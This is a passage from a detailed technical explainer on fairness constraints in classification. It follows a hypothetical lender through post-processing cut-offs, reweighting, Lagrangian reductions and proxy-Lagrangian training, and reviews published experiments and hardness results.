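subject to |x_A − x_B| ≤ r and |y_A − y_B| ≤ r

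with each point inside the region that its own group can reach. With scores, that region is the area enclosed by the group's ROC curve once straight lines have bridged any dents in it.

If our lender has only the decisions and sets r at 5 points, the solution is half the full adjustment. The lender refuses 1 in 22 of the group A applicants the model approved and approves 1 in 22 of the group B applicants the model refused, and accuracy is 79.8%.

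The lender may not need the random draw if the model gives each applicant a score. Suppose 35 of the 300 people approved in group A have a score of 0.57, the lowest among those approved, and 20 of those 35 would repay. The lender raises group A's cut-off just enough to refuse all 35. Group A's true positive rate falls to 73.3% and its false positive rate to 15%, both within 5 percentage points of group B's. Overall accuracy is 81.1%.

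We chose those 35 people so that the numbers would fit exactly, but the explanation applies generally. Exact equality forces the better-predicted group to a point below its own curve, which can be reached only by choosing between cut-offs at random. With some tolerance, each group can stay on its own curve, and each point on a smooth curve corresponds to a single cut-off. In Cruz and Hardt's example using census income data, a tolerance of 5 points was enough to remove the need for chance. A larger difference between the curves would need a larger tolerance.

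### Woodworth's counterexample

Hardt and colleagues also argued that a lender loses little by ignoring the constraint during training. They compared the lender's score with the best possible one, which gives each person's true probability of repaying. Their measure of the difference, d, is the largest gap between the two scores in the share of people above any one cut-off, among people with the same group and true outcome. The adjusted rule has an expected loss at most 2√2 × d above that of the best rule satisfying equalized odds. If d is 1 percentage point and every mistake counts as 1, the adjusted rule is at most 2.8 percentage points less accurate than that best rule.

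A year later, Woodworth and colleagues showed how bad the results can be when this condition fails. In their example, half of all outcomes are positive. The binary protected attribute matches the outcome 99% of the time. One other feature matches it 98% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the group. A classifier trained only to avoid mistakes uses only the protected attribute, because it is slightly more accurate than the feature, and so approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. They prove the result for a range of error rates.

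Post-processing can't repair this classifier. Its decision depends only on group membership, so the only adjusted rules that satisfy equalized odds give every applicant the same chance of acceptance, for example by tossing a coin for each one. Such a rule is wrong half the time. A rule that used the other feature would have satisfied equalized odds exactly and been wrong only 2% of the time.

The failure comes from discarding the scores. In this example, the best possible score for the favoured group is above 99.9% when the feature is positive and 67% when it is negative. For the other group, the scores are 33% and below 0.1%. A cut-off of 80% for the favoured group and 20% for the other would approve exactly the people with a positive feature, which is the nearly perfect rule.

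A second example is harder to dismiss because keeping the scores doesn't help. The lender may use only a limited number of features. A model that minimises squared error under that limit again picks the protected attribute, so its score contains no information about the better feature. With the same error rates, the best fair model of this kind has an average squared error of about 0.02, while the adjusted one has 0.25, no better than giving everybody a score of one half. A bank is in roughly this position if it uses a short scorecard so that staff can explain it, though real features are seldom so neatly arranged.

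Woodworth and colleagues concluded that a developer has to account for non-discrimination during training, but they still used post-processing. Their procedure trains a model on half the data under an approximate non-discrimination constraint, then uses the other half to adjust the model's decisions and reduce the remaining discrimination.

### The comparison of 11,000 models

Over the following years, researchers published many methods that they reported as improvements on post-processing. Cruz and Hardt thought two mistakes had distorted the comparisons. Researchers usually required post-processing to meet exact equality, while letting their own methods fall somewhat short of it. They also compared methods that started from different underlying models, so a new method could appear better only because its scores predicted better.

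The relaxed linear program deals with the first mistake. Cruz and Hardt address the second with a step they call unprocessing, which takes a model trained to be fair and chooses a separate cut-off for each group to maximize accuracy alone. This undoes the fairness constraint as far as cut-offs can and shows how informative the model's scores are. Any two models can then be compared, because both are now unconstrained.

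They combined standard learning algorithms with five fairness methods, two that alter the data and three that alter training. Including the algorithms used without a fairness method, there were 20 combinations. They trained each combination 50 times on each of 11 tasks, varying the settings, which produced 1,000 models per task and 11,000 in total. Most of the tasks used US census records to predict things such as income, employment or health insurance, with race as the protected attribute. One used a survey of medical spending.

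On each task, they unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the one with the highest accuracy on validation data. They then post-processed that model at every tolerance, in steps of one percentage point, and tested it on new records. It matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within the margin of error. The fairness methods also took longer to train, and one widely used method took about ten times as long as the same algorithm without a constraint.

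Fairness methods can still be useful, although some readers take this to mean they are not. In three of the five main census tasks, the model with the best scores had been trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation may explain why some of these models predict better, and they mention other researchers' evidence that constraints can help when labels contain errors. They advise taking the most accurate scores available, whatever their source, and adjusting the cut-offs afterwards.

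The experiment also used only tables of people's characteristics, not images or text. Standard algorithms probably come close to the best possible score on such tables, so the theorem of Hardt and colleagues would predict the result. Cruz and Hardt examined only equalized odds and could include only methods with usable public code. For a lender that has tabular data and is allowed to use group membership, the experiment is still strong evidence that Woodworth's examples are rare in practice.

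*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) describes a 2023 proof by Globus-Harris and colleagues that post-processing performs as well as constrained training if the original scores are multicalibrated. This roughly means that the scores are calibrated in many overlapping subgroups as well as overall. The scores in Woodworth's second example clearly are not multicalibrated. Everyone in the favoured group gets the same score of about 99%, although the true chance of a positive outcome is above 99.9% for those with a positive feature and only 67% for the rest.

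### What work in 2025 and 2026 adds

Recent experiments mostly support post-processing. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds a learned correction to an existing model's output. On three standard tabular datasets, its trade-off between accuracy and fairness was almost identical to that of a method applied during training. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tests models trained on artificial records that protect the privacy of the people in the original data. For these models, post-processing was the most reliable kind of intervention, although a variant designed to also keep scores calibrated gave erratic results. Training a model under a fairness constraint and then adjusting its decisions doesn't seem to help much. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), this combination generally performed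 between the two methods used separately.

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, extend the linear program to several criteria at once, including predictive parity. Precision is a ratio, so it doesn't fit into a linear program directly. But requiring a precision of at least c in a group with base rate p means that

p × true positive rate ≥ c × [p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate]

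and this is linear once c is a fixed number. Their method tries many target values for precision, solves a linear program for each and keeps the best solution.

With a 5-point tolerance on selection rates, on both error rates and on precision, accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on the Compas data and from 79% to 69% on census incomes. A rule chosen with knowledge of the test outcomes reached only 62% and 69%, so the loss comes mostly from the constraints. Jiang and Dobriban report that their method changes few decisions, about 6% on Compas and 3% on incomes, but those percentages include only the random changes made after the cut-offs have moved. The 10-point drop in accuracy on incomes means that at least 10% of decisions there differ from those of the original model.

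Choosing the cut-offs takes more care in practice than in theory. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied the post-processing tool in Fairlearn, a popular open-source toolkit, to eight prediction problems. Under a demographic parity constraint, the gap shrank in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 points, but grew in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5.

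Most of the failures with large gaps came from very small groups. The Compas test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and groups this small can heavily affect a gap measured between the highest and lowest group. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, 13 of the 14 gaps shrank. In the remaining case, a random forest predicting students' results, the tool had chosen its cut-offs on the same records that trained the model. The forest had memorised those records, so it scored far better on them than it would on new students. The gap rose from 24 points to 36. When Narla chose the cut-offs on separate records, the gap fell to less than 1 point.

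Narla's loan data also show that an adjusted model can reach parity by wrongly predicting default for many more borrowers. Before the adjustment, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes as for those in the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from under 4%. Only 20% of them actually defaulted. Part of this change is unrelated to fairness, because the tool also switched to a measure of accuracy that gives defaulters and repayers equal weight.

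### Setting the trade-off after training

A lender may need to change its tolerance after training, perhaps because a regulator asks for a smaller gap. With post-processing, it only has to solve for new cut-offs, whereas most methods that work during training require retraining the model. Some recent methods are designed to combine this flexibility with a model trained for the purpose.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, train one neural network with two complete sets of parameters, one aimed at accuracy and the other at a small gap. The user picks a number α between 0 and 1, and the model runs on a weighted average of the two sets. To make every setting usable, training draws a new α at each step and minimises

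average loss + α × gap in average scores

using the averaged parameters. This took 36% more training time than a single ordinary network and twice the memory. On one census task, it needed 4.25 seconds, compared with 3.53 for one model trained at a fixed setting, so it saves time as soon as the user wants two settings. Its results were about as good as those of separately trained models. But α isn't a tolerance. A lender that needs a gap of at most 5 points must try several values and measure the gap at each.

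Sakata and Fukuchi let the user specify the tolerance directly. They observe that relaxing a constraint only changes decisions about people whose scores lie between the strictest cut-off and the relaxed one. Their method therefore trains the network's internal features so that scores in this range cluster near the strictest cut-off, then applies the pair of cut-offs given earlier. Relaxing the constraint slightly then recovers more of the lost accuracy.

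On two sets of face images and two tabular datasets, this method gave a better overall trade-off than setting cut-offs on an ordinary model. The improvement was largest for one of the image datasets and small for census incomes, where little improvement is possible according to Cruz and Hardt's results. One method that requires retraining for each setting scored higher on the main measure for two of the four datasets, but it produced more bad settings. Sakata and Fukuchi handle demographic parity with two groups and leave equalized odds for later work.

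### Needing to know the group

A lender can apply a different cut-off to each group only if it knows every applicant's group when it decides. Many lenders don't have this information, and using it carries the legal risks already described.

Xian and Zhao offer a version that estimates group membership from the other features. For demographic parity, each applicant gets a personal cut-off, which is the average of the groups' cut-offs weighted by the applicant's estimated chance of belonging to each group. If the cut-offs were 0.50 for group A and 0.40 for group B, an applicant with a 70% chance of belonging to group B would face 0.43. Equalized odds requires estimating the group and the true outcome jointly, since the lender knows neither. How well the constraint holds depends on how accurate these estimates are. An applicant from group A who lives in a neighbourhood where most people belong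 to group B gets much of B's adjustment. The lender also ends up guessing people's race or sex to decide on their loans, which many applicants would dislike more than being asked.

Other methods avoid guessing a person's group but offer weaker guarantees. *CAFP* (2026) averages the model's predictions over counterfactual versions of the same person with a different protected attribute. This provably narrows the gap in equalized odds but doesn't guarantee parity. The network of Han and colleagues uses group labels only in training. They cite post-processing's need for those labels at decision time as a reason to look for alternatives.

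### Justifying a random refusal

In the full adjustment, a random draw denies loans to 27 people in group A whom the model had approved. If one of them asks why, the draw is the only reason the lender can truthfully give. Another applicant with an identical file may have got the loan. The rejected applicant could also apply again the next day and have a 10 in 11 chance of approval, unless the lender keeps a record of the first draw.

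Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) collect the objections to such rules in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. Randomising discards information the lender already has. It is also unfair within the group, because the people who lose are the unlucky ones rather than those whose cases were most doubtful. The two-cut-off version partly answers this by randomising only for people who score between the cut-offs. Jiang and Dobriban acknowledge that their method may randomise anyone's decision, and suggest restricting it to fewer people as future work.

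Narla found that identical runs of the Fairlearn tool gave different results, and traced this practical problem to random draws in its prediction step. Fixing the starting point of the random number generator made the results repeatable, which an auditor would need, but it doesn't give the refused applicant a better reason for the decision.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) defends lotteries. It argues that when several people have a claim to something scarce, a lottery acknowledges the claims of those who miss out, while always choosing the highest score does not. The argument is persuasive for a fixed number of school places or donated organs, but it fits our lender poorly because the lender isn't short of loans. The lender uses its draw to lower a group's average, so the odds don't depend on the strength of anyone's claim.

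Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose collecting more information instead. A lender could ask for additional documents in the group that its model predicts worse, or continue asking any applicant until her estimated chance of repaying is clearly high or clearly low. They tested this on four datasets, including one of 70,305 Mexican households that a welfare programme might classify as poor or not. With the same average amount of information per person, their method made fewer errors in both groups than randomisation did. They assumed that every piece of information costs the same and that people can supply it when asked. Our lender would check some of the 288 refused applicants in group B again to find the 36 who would repay. The adjustment instead approves 1 in 11 of the 288 at random, which finds about 3 of those 36.

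## Training a model under the constraint

Separate cut-offs for each group work only if the lender knows every applicant's group when it decides, and they can't restore information that the model discarded in training. A lender with either problem has to build the constraint into training. Researchers have proposed hundreds of methods for reducing bias, but according to *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025), they usually compare new methods with a small established set, most of it from 2016 to 2019.

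### Reweighting the records

The simplest approach changes how much each record counts. Kamiran and Calders sort the training records into cells by group and outcome, and give every record in a cell the weight

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The fraction is the share of records the cell would have if group and outcome were independent, divided by the share it actually has.

| | Records | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Weighted records |
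|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 300 | 25.2% | 30% | 0.84 | 252 |
| Group A, would default | 300 | 34.8% | 30% | 1.16 | 348 |
| Group B, would repay | 120 | 16.8% | 12% | 1.40 | 168 |
| Group B, would default | 280 | 23.2% | 28% | 0.83 | 232 |

After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 42%. The lender then trains the model as usual, except that it multiplies each record's loss by the record's weight. The lender needs group labels to train the model but not to make decisions.

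For learning algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the dataset to match the weighted cell sizes, dropping some records and duplicating others. Choosing borderline records first worked better than choosing at random. With a decision tree on US census incomes, this version cut the gap in selection rates from 16.5 percentage points to 3.3 and lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%.

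Kamiran and Calders argue only that a model trained on balanced data is "likely" to make more balanced decisions. Our lender's present model shows why they can't guarantee this. Its true and false positive rates are the same on the weighted records as on the original ones, because everyone in a cell has the same weight. Its weighted selection rates are therefore 45.2% in group A and 35.2% in group B, a gap of 10 points even though the weighted data are perfectly balanced. Among the real applicants, the gap is still 22 points. Training on the weighted records might produce a different model, but the weighted loss is still a sum over individual records and has no term for the gap.

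Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, study the same weakness in boosting. Boosting builds a model from many very simple rules, and before adding each rule it puts more weight on the records that the model still gets wrong. Asiaee and Aryan then adjust those weights. In their version for equal opportunity, the total weight on people with a positive outcome may differ between groups by at most ε, and they choose the weights closest to boosting's own within that limit. They stress that the limit applies to the weights and guarantees nothing about the classifier. Each rule still minimises weighted error, and the final decision combines all the rules, so balancing the weights in any one round does not control it.

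They tested this on three datasets, with ten random splits of each. The table gives accuracy and the gap in true positive rates.

| | Census incomes | German credit | Compas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | 85.4%, 18.5 points | 74.5%, 9.7 points | 66.9%, 18.8 points |
| Reweighting | 85.3%, 11.5 points | 74.9%, 5.7 points | 66.2%, 17.9 points |
| Projected boosting, ε = 0.25 | 81.1%, 4.3 points | 73.3%, 4.6 points | 66.9%, 18.8 points |
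| Projected boosting, ε = 0.10 | 80.4%, 2.9 points | 73.5%, 6.3 points | 66.0%, 16.9 points |

Reweighting closed over a third of the gap on census incomes and almost none of it on Compas. The comparison is a little unfair because reweighting aims at equal selection rates, but balancing the positive cases directly did hardly better on Compas. With ε at 0.25, balancing changed nothing on Compas because the weights usually met the limit already. Our lender would also see no change at first, because people who would repay make up 30% of its records in group A and 12% in group B, and that difference of 0.18 is within the limit.

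The large improvement on census incomes also needs some caution, because the experiment doesn't separate the effects of balance and stopping early. Projected boosting stops when new rules trained on the balanced weights no longer beat chance on the original weights. On average, that happened after 10 rounds with ε at 0.25 and after about 5 with ε at 0.10, while ordinary boosting ran for 100 rounds.

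### Writing the constraint in linear form

A method that guarantees something about decisions has to put the decisions themselves into the constraint. Agarwal and colleagues write the problem as

minimise err(h) subject to M μ(h) ≤ c

where h is the classifier and err(h) is its share of mistakes. The vector μ(h) lists averages of the classifier's decisions, each taken over a fixed set of people. Each row of the matrix M combines those averages into one quantity, and c holds the limit for each row.

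Demographic parity needs three averages: the selection rates in group A, in group B and among everyone. For our lender, μ = (0.50, 0.28, 0.412). Each group's rate can be neither too far above nor too far below the overall rate, which makes four rows.

| What the row limits | Entry for A | Entry for B | Entry for everyone | Our lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A above the overall rate | 1 | 0 | −1 | 8.8 points |
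| A below the overall rate | −1 | 0 | 1 | −8.8 points |
| B above the overall rate | 0 | 1 | −1 | −13.2 points |
| B below the overall rate | 0 | −1 | 1 | 13.2 points |

Setting every entry of c to 3 percentage points is the same as allowing a gap of 5 points between the groups. This is because group A makes up 60% of applicants, so group B's distance from the overall rate is always 60% of the gap. The lender violates the constraints in the first and last rows.

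Equalized odds uses the same four rows twice. The three averages are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.771 among people who would repay, and 0.20, 0.10 and 0.152 among people who would default. Equal opportunity uses only the averages for people who would repay.

The form of the limit affects how training satisfies it. Cotter and colleagues generally prefer to limit a difference rather than a ratio. If no group's false positive rate may exceed 125% of the overall rate, a group may be 2.5 points above an overall rate of 10%, but 10 points above an overall rate of 40%. Training can therefore loosen the limit by approving more defaulters in every group. They also prefer comparing each group with everyone to comparing small groups with each other, because a constraint computed on few records is easier to overfit.

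### Precision and other ratios

Precision and calibration don't fit this form, because the set of people each average in μ is taken over must not depend on the classifier. A fixed minimum for precision can still be imposed, as it was in Jiang and Dobriban's linear program. The difficulty arises when the lender wants the two precisions to be equal but doesn't specify their value.

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, avoid this problem by trying many fixed ranges. Suppose the lower precision must be at least 95% of the higher one. With steps of 0.05, their method solves 19 problems, each requiring both precisions to lie in a given range, and keeps the most accurate solution. The sixteenth range runs from 75% to 84.2%. Our lender's present model, with precisions of 80% and 75%, fits this range even though its ratio is only 93.75%, so the method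 guarantees the 95% rule only up to an error of one step. Smaller steps reduce this error but require solving more problems, and the number of problems multiplies with each additional ratio the lender wants to control.

Celis and colleagues first estimate how features, groups and outcomes occur together, for instance by logistic regression, and their guarantee weakens as those estimates get worse. Their method produces yes-or-no decisions, so it offers predictive parity but doesn't calibrate scores.

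### Turning the constraint into a price for each applicant

A Lagrange multiplier puts a price on violating a constraint. Let λ be the price of the gap in selection rates. Instead of minimising error under a limit, the lender minimises

error rate + λ × (selection rate in A − selection rate in B)

Suppose λ is 0.05. One more approval in group A widens the gap by 1/600, which adds 0.05/600 to the penalty. A mistake about one applicant adds 1/1,000 to the error rate, so this increase is equivalent to 0.083 mistakes. One more approval in group B narrows the gap by 1/400, which reduces the penalty by the equivalent of 0.125 mistakes.

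| | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Cheaper decision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 0.083 | 1 | Approve | 0.917 |
| Group A, would default | 1.083 | 0 | Refuse | 1.083 |
| Group B, would repay | −0.125 | 1 | Approve | 1.125 |
| Group B, would default | 0.875 | 0 | Refuse | 0.875 |

The loss from each decision about an applicant now doesn't depend on the decisions about anyone else. A learning algorithm that accepts weights can minimise the total loss by using the decision with the lower loss as each applicant's label and the difference between the two losses as the weight. Applicants affect each other only through λ, and the remaining task is to find its right value.

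If the model may use the group, approving someone in group A who will repay with probability p has an expected loss of 1 − p + 0.083, and refusing her has an expected loss of p. Approval has the lower loss when p is above 0.542. In group B, it has the lower loss when 1 − p − 0.125 is below p, so the cut-off is 0.4375. Without the added terms 0.083 and −0.125, both cut-offs would be 0.50. Sakata and Fukuchi's formula also gives cut-offs of 0.542 and 0.4375 at t = 0.05, so the t in post-processing was a Lagrange multiplier too.

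If the model may not use an applicant's group, training can adjust predictions only through what can be inferred about the group from the features. The result is much the same adjustment as Xian and Zhao's method makes, but without an explicit estimate of each applicant's group. An opponent in court could compare this adjustment to a separate cut-off for each group.

Reweighting is a special case of the same scheme. Agarwal and colleagues note that penalties on the gaps in equalized odds can reproduce Kamiran and Calders's weights. For our lender, the weights 0.84, 1.16, 1.40 and 0.83 correspond to a penalty of 0.048 on the gap in true positive rates and 0.048 on the gap in false positive rates. Reweighting sets these penalties from the base rates before training and never checks whether they are large enough.

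### The reductions algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm finds the prices by trial. They call it a reduction because it turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary weighted ones, which existing software can solve. With one multiplier for each row of M, the quantity to balance is the Lagrangian

L(h, λ) = err(h) + λ₁ × (violation of row 1) + λ₂ × (violation of row 2) + …

where a row's violation is its value minus its limit, and is negative if the classifier has room to spare. One can treat this as a game. The first player picks a classifier to make L small, and the second sets the prices, up to a total of B, to make L large. If the classifier breaks a limit, the second player gains by raising that price. At an equilibrium neither can gain by changing course, and the classifier then has the lowest error that the limits allow, provided that B is large enough.

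Each round of the algorithm has four steps.

1. It converts the current prices into a cost of approving and a cost of refusing for every training record.
2. A standard learner trains a classifier on those costs.
3. The algorithm measures how far the new classifier breaks each limit. It keeps a running score θ for each row, and adds η times the violation to it, where η sets the size of the steps.
4. It computes new prices, λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂) + …).

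All scores start at zero. The penalties for being above and below the overall rate then cancel, so the first classifier is the one that ordinary training would produce. If that is our lender's present model, it breaks the limit on group B's shortfall by 13.2 − 3 = 10.2 points. With η at 10, the term exp(θ) for that row grows by a factor of 2.8. The opposite row, which limits how far B may exceed the overall rate, is met by 16.2 points, so its term shrinks to a fifth of its size. The method is called exponentiated gradient because it multiplies the terms in this way.

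The algorithm stops when neither player could improve on its average play by more than a chosen amount ν. It then outputs the average of all the classifiers so far. To decide about an applicant, the lender picks one at random and applies it.

Our example shows why the answer may have to be an average of classifiers. Suppose the learner can use only the calibrated scores from earlier, which are 0.80 and 0.20 in group A and 0.75 and 0.125 in group B. While the penalty on the gap is below 0.30, the learner returns the present classifier, and the gap stays at 22 points. Just above 0.30, the reduction in penalty from approving people in group B with a score of 0.125 outweighs the risk of lending to them, so the learner returns a classifier that approves everyone in group B. No penalty makes it return anything in between. The algorithm's penalty therefore moves up and down around 0.30, and the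 average mixes the two classifiers. Using the present one 76.4% of the time and the other 23.6% of the time gives group B a selection rate of 45%, which brings the gap within the 5-point tolerance. Accuracy falls from 81.6% to 76.5%.

That mixture is equivalent to approving 68 of the 288 refused applicants at random, so the objections to random decisions apply in full. With richer features, the learner would have many classifiers to choose from, and those in the mixture might disagree about fewer people. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a grid of penalty weights and returns the single classifier with the best trade-off. With two groups, the grid has one dimension for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, it has three and six, which they consider too much computation in both cases.

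On the training data, the algorithm's error is at most 2ν above the lowest possible, and no limit is exceeded by more than (1 + 2ν)/B. Holding the excess to about 1 percentage point with ν at 0.01 requires a B of about 100, which puts the worst-case bound on the number of rounds for two groups at about 2.6 billion. That bound is of little practical use, though the algorithm may stop sooner because it ends as soon as its own check is met. The guarantee also assumes a learner that finds the best classifier for any set of costs, but real learners only approximate the best classifier.

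### Experiments with the reductions algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression and boosted decision trees. They used census incomes (48,842 records), Compas (7,918), a study of who passes the US bar exam (20,649) and the Dutch census (60,420), and kept a quarter of each for testing. In one version of the income data, sex and race together defined four groups. They ran the algorithm with different limits on how far a group's rate could differ from the overall rate, from 0.1 to 10 percentage points. They compared it with an unconstrained model, with Hardt and colleagues' post-processing and, for demographic parity, with Kamiran and Calders's reweighting and relabelling.

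The reductions algorithm generally matched or beat the alternatives. Most methods removed much of the gap with little loss of accuracy, and the Dutch census was the main exception. Reweighting gave good accuracy for the gap it reached, but that gap was often still substantial. Relabelling frequently had both lower accuracy and a larger gap than another method. Post-processing brought the gap to about zero, but it sometimes made more errors than the reductions algorithm did at a similar gap.

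Cruz and Hardt's criticism of unequal comparisons applies to these results, because Agarwal and colleagues ran post-processing only at exact equality. The reductions algorithm still has one clear advantage in not needing the group at decision time. But every model in these experiments had the group as a feature, so the results don't show what a lender would lose by giving it up.

Asiaee and Aryan's comparison also included the reductions algorithm. The gap in true positive rates was exactly zero on census incomes, with 76.1% accuracy, and on German credit, with 70.0%. Neither figure varied across the ten random splits. About 76% of people in the census data earn less than $50,000, and 70% of the German borrowers are good risks, so the algorithm probably gave everyone in each dataset the same prediction, which always satisfies equal opportunity. On Compas, the algorithm cut the gap from 18.8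 points to 5.0, but accuracy fell from 66.9% to 58.6%.

### Rates have no useful gradient

Neural networks train by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Group B's selection rate changes only when somebody's score crosses the cut-off, in steps of 1/400. A tiny change in the parameters usually carries nobody across, so the rate's gradient is zero and gives no direction to follow. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a learner that handles costs exactly. Cotter and colleagues wanted a method that works with gradients.

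The usual remedy is to replace the rate with a surrogate, a quantity that changes gradually as the scores change. Suppose f is an applicant's score and the lender approves her if f is at least 0. The rate counts her as 1 if she is approved and 0 if she is not. A common surrogate, the hinge, counts her as max(0, 1 + f), which is never below the true count. But an applicant with a score of 3 counts as four approvals, and one refused with a score of −0.5 counts as half an approval. A limit on the surrogate may therefore be much stricter than the same limit on the rate, or may fail to enforce the limit on the rate.

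Average scores illustrate the second danger. Our lender's average score is 0.50 in group A and 0.30 in group B. Suppose training raises the score of the 288 refused applicants in group B from 0.125 to 0.40. The group's average becomes 0.28 × 0.75 + 0.72 × 0.40, or 0.498, and the gap in averages shrinks from 0.20 to 0.002. But 0.40 is still below the cut-off of 0.5, so the lender makes the same decisions as before, and the gap in selection rates is still 22 points.

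A well-known surrogate by Zafar and colleagues has this weakness. Celis and colleagues list it among the methods that replace the criterion with a proxy. For demographic parity, it limits the covariance between group membership and the signed distance from the decision boundary:

(1/n) × [(a₁ − ā) × d(x₁) + … + (aₙ − ā) × d(xₙ)]

Here a is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, ā is the average of a, and the distance d(x) is positive for people the model approves and negative for those it refuses. With two groups, the covariance equals the product of the groups' shares (0.6 × 0.4 for our lender) multiplied by the difference between their average distances. If the distance is the score minus 0.5, raising those 288 scores cuts the covariance from 0.048 to 0.0005 without changing any decision. Limiting the covariance does make training easier. In a linear model, the distance is a weighted sum of features,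 so the limit is linear in the parameters, and standard software can find the best model that meets it.

### The proxy-Lagrangian

Cotter and colleagues noticed that only one player in the game needs gradients. Choosing the model's parameters by gradient descent requires a smooth quantity. Setting the prices requires only the value of each violation, and anyone can compute that by counting decisions. In their proxy-Lagrangian, the two players therefore minimise and maximise different things. The model's parameters minimise

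λ₁ × average loss + λ₂ × (surrogate violation 1) + λ₃ × (surrogate violation 2) + …

while the multipliers, which sum to 1, maximise

λ₂ × (true violation 1) + λ₃ × (true violation 2) + …

In the example with scores of 0.40, the surrogate gap is nearly zero but the counted gap is still 22 points. The multiplier on the surrogate keeps rising, and training keeps pushing up scores in group B until some of them cross the cut-off.

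Neural networks add another difficulty because their training problem is not convex. In a convex problem, a weighted average of two models' parameters does at least as well as the same weighted average of their results, and the game has an equilibrium with one model and one set of penalty weights. Without convexity, such an equilibrium may not exist. Training can then swing between very different models, as it did between the two classifiers in our example, and the final model may be bad. An equilibrium does exist if the player who chooses the model may choose a probability distribution over models instead.

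The algorithm therefore saves the models from all T rounds and treats them as a random mixture. For the proxy-Lagrangian, each model's probability is proportional to λ₁ in its round, which is high when the limits hold and low otherwise. A lender would probably not want to store thousands of models, so Cotter and colleagues then reduce the number in the mixture. They measure each saved model's loss and true violations, then solve a linear program for the best probabilities. With m constraints, some best solution uses at most m + 1 models. Only one limit binds in our example, so two classifiers are enough.

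In expectation, the mixture nearly satisfies the true constraints, and its loss is nearly as low as that of the best single model that satisfies the surrogate constraints. This result requires a surrogate that is never below the true violation and a training procedure that comes close to the best parameters in every round. The experiments use ordinary gradient descent instead, which is not guaranteed to come close for neural networks.

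The test results below give the error rate, then how far the worst-affected group exceeded its limit. A negative figure means that every group was within its limit. The bank and census models are linear, and the Compas model is a small neural network. The constraints limit the selection rates of five age groups in the bank model and true positive rates in the other two.

| | Bank marketing | Census incomes | Compas |
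|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 9.4%, 1.5 points | 14.3%, 5.6 points | 31.1%, 10.8 points |
| Hinge for both players, last model | 11.4%, −2.0 points | 15.5%, −2.5 points | 32.3%, 10.0 points |
| Hinge for both players, small mixture | 9.5%, −0.3 points | 14.4%, 0.3 points | 36.8%, 2.8 points |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, last model | 9.5%, −0.4 points | 14.4%, 2.2 points | 31.6%, 4.8 points |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, small mixture | 9.5%, 0.2 points | 14.3%, 5.6 points | 31.7%, 1.1 points |

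The hinge was too strict on the bank data, where the last model predicted the more common outcome for everybody. Such a model satisfies any limit on selection rates but is useless. On Compas the hinge was too loose, and the last model left the true gap about as large as it had been without a constraint. The proxy-Lagrangian mixture removed most of that gap while adding about half a percentage point of error.

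It failed on census incomes, though, where its violation was as large as the unconstrained model's. Part of the violation came from poor generalization to new data, but the mixture also exceeded its limit by 1.8 points on the training data, where the hinge mixture met the limit. Cotter and colleagues also tried a simpler way of updating the multipliers, which has no theoretical guarantee. Its mixture exceeded the census limit by only 0.6 points. Its best single model on Compas, which they picked using the training data, met every limit on the test data with an error rate of 31.0%. A lender that wants to avoid random decisions has some reason to look first for a single model that meets the limits, even though no theorem guarantees that one exists.

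### Why no algorithm handles every case

Woodworth and colleagues proved that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Without a constraint, finding the linear model with the lowest hinge loss is a convex problem and easy to solve. They then required approvals to satisfy equalized odds approximately, with both gaps below α. For any α and ε below 1/8, any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case to find such a rule with a loss within ε of that of the best exactly non-discriminatory linear model. A tolerance of 5 points is well inside that range. The result holds even if the rule can be randomised or non-linear.

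The theorem relies on the unproved assumption that refuting random K-XOR formulas is hard. A K-XOR formula is a long list of conditions, each stating whether an odd or an even number of K chosen yes-or-no variables are "yes". Refuting it means proving that no assignment of the variables comes close to meeting all the conditions. Daniely had already used this assumption to show that a certain prediction problem is hard. Woodworth and colleagues take that problem as one group and add a second group containing only two kinds of people. They set the proportions so that a rule with a low loss and similar error rates in both groups must predict accurately in the first group. Any fast algorithm for the constrained problem would therefore also solve Daniely's problem.

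The theorem rules out a method that is both fast and reliable on every possible dataset, which explains why practical methods either assume a perfect learner or use a surrogate. It doesn't mean that a lender's own data are hard. It is also consistent with the work of Agarwal and colleagues, whose algorithm assumes a learner that finds the best classifier for any costs. For linear classifiers, that task is already hard in the worst case, with or without a constraint.

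Woodworth and colleagues offer a surrogate of their own, which they call equalized correlations. With R as the model's output and cov and var for covariance and variance, it requires

cov(R, A) × var(Y) = cov(R, Y) × cov(Y, A)

The condition allows the output to be related to the group only as far as the true outcome accounts for the relationship. For our lender's decisions, the true outcome accounts for a 12.4-point gap in selection rates, but the actual gap is 22 points, so the decisions violate the condition. The condition is weaker than equalized odds because a higher true positive rate in group A could cancel out a higher false positive rate in group B. The two are equivalent for linear models when features, group and outcome jointly follow a normal distribution, but yes-or-no outcomes never meet this requirement.

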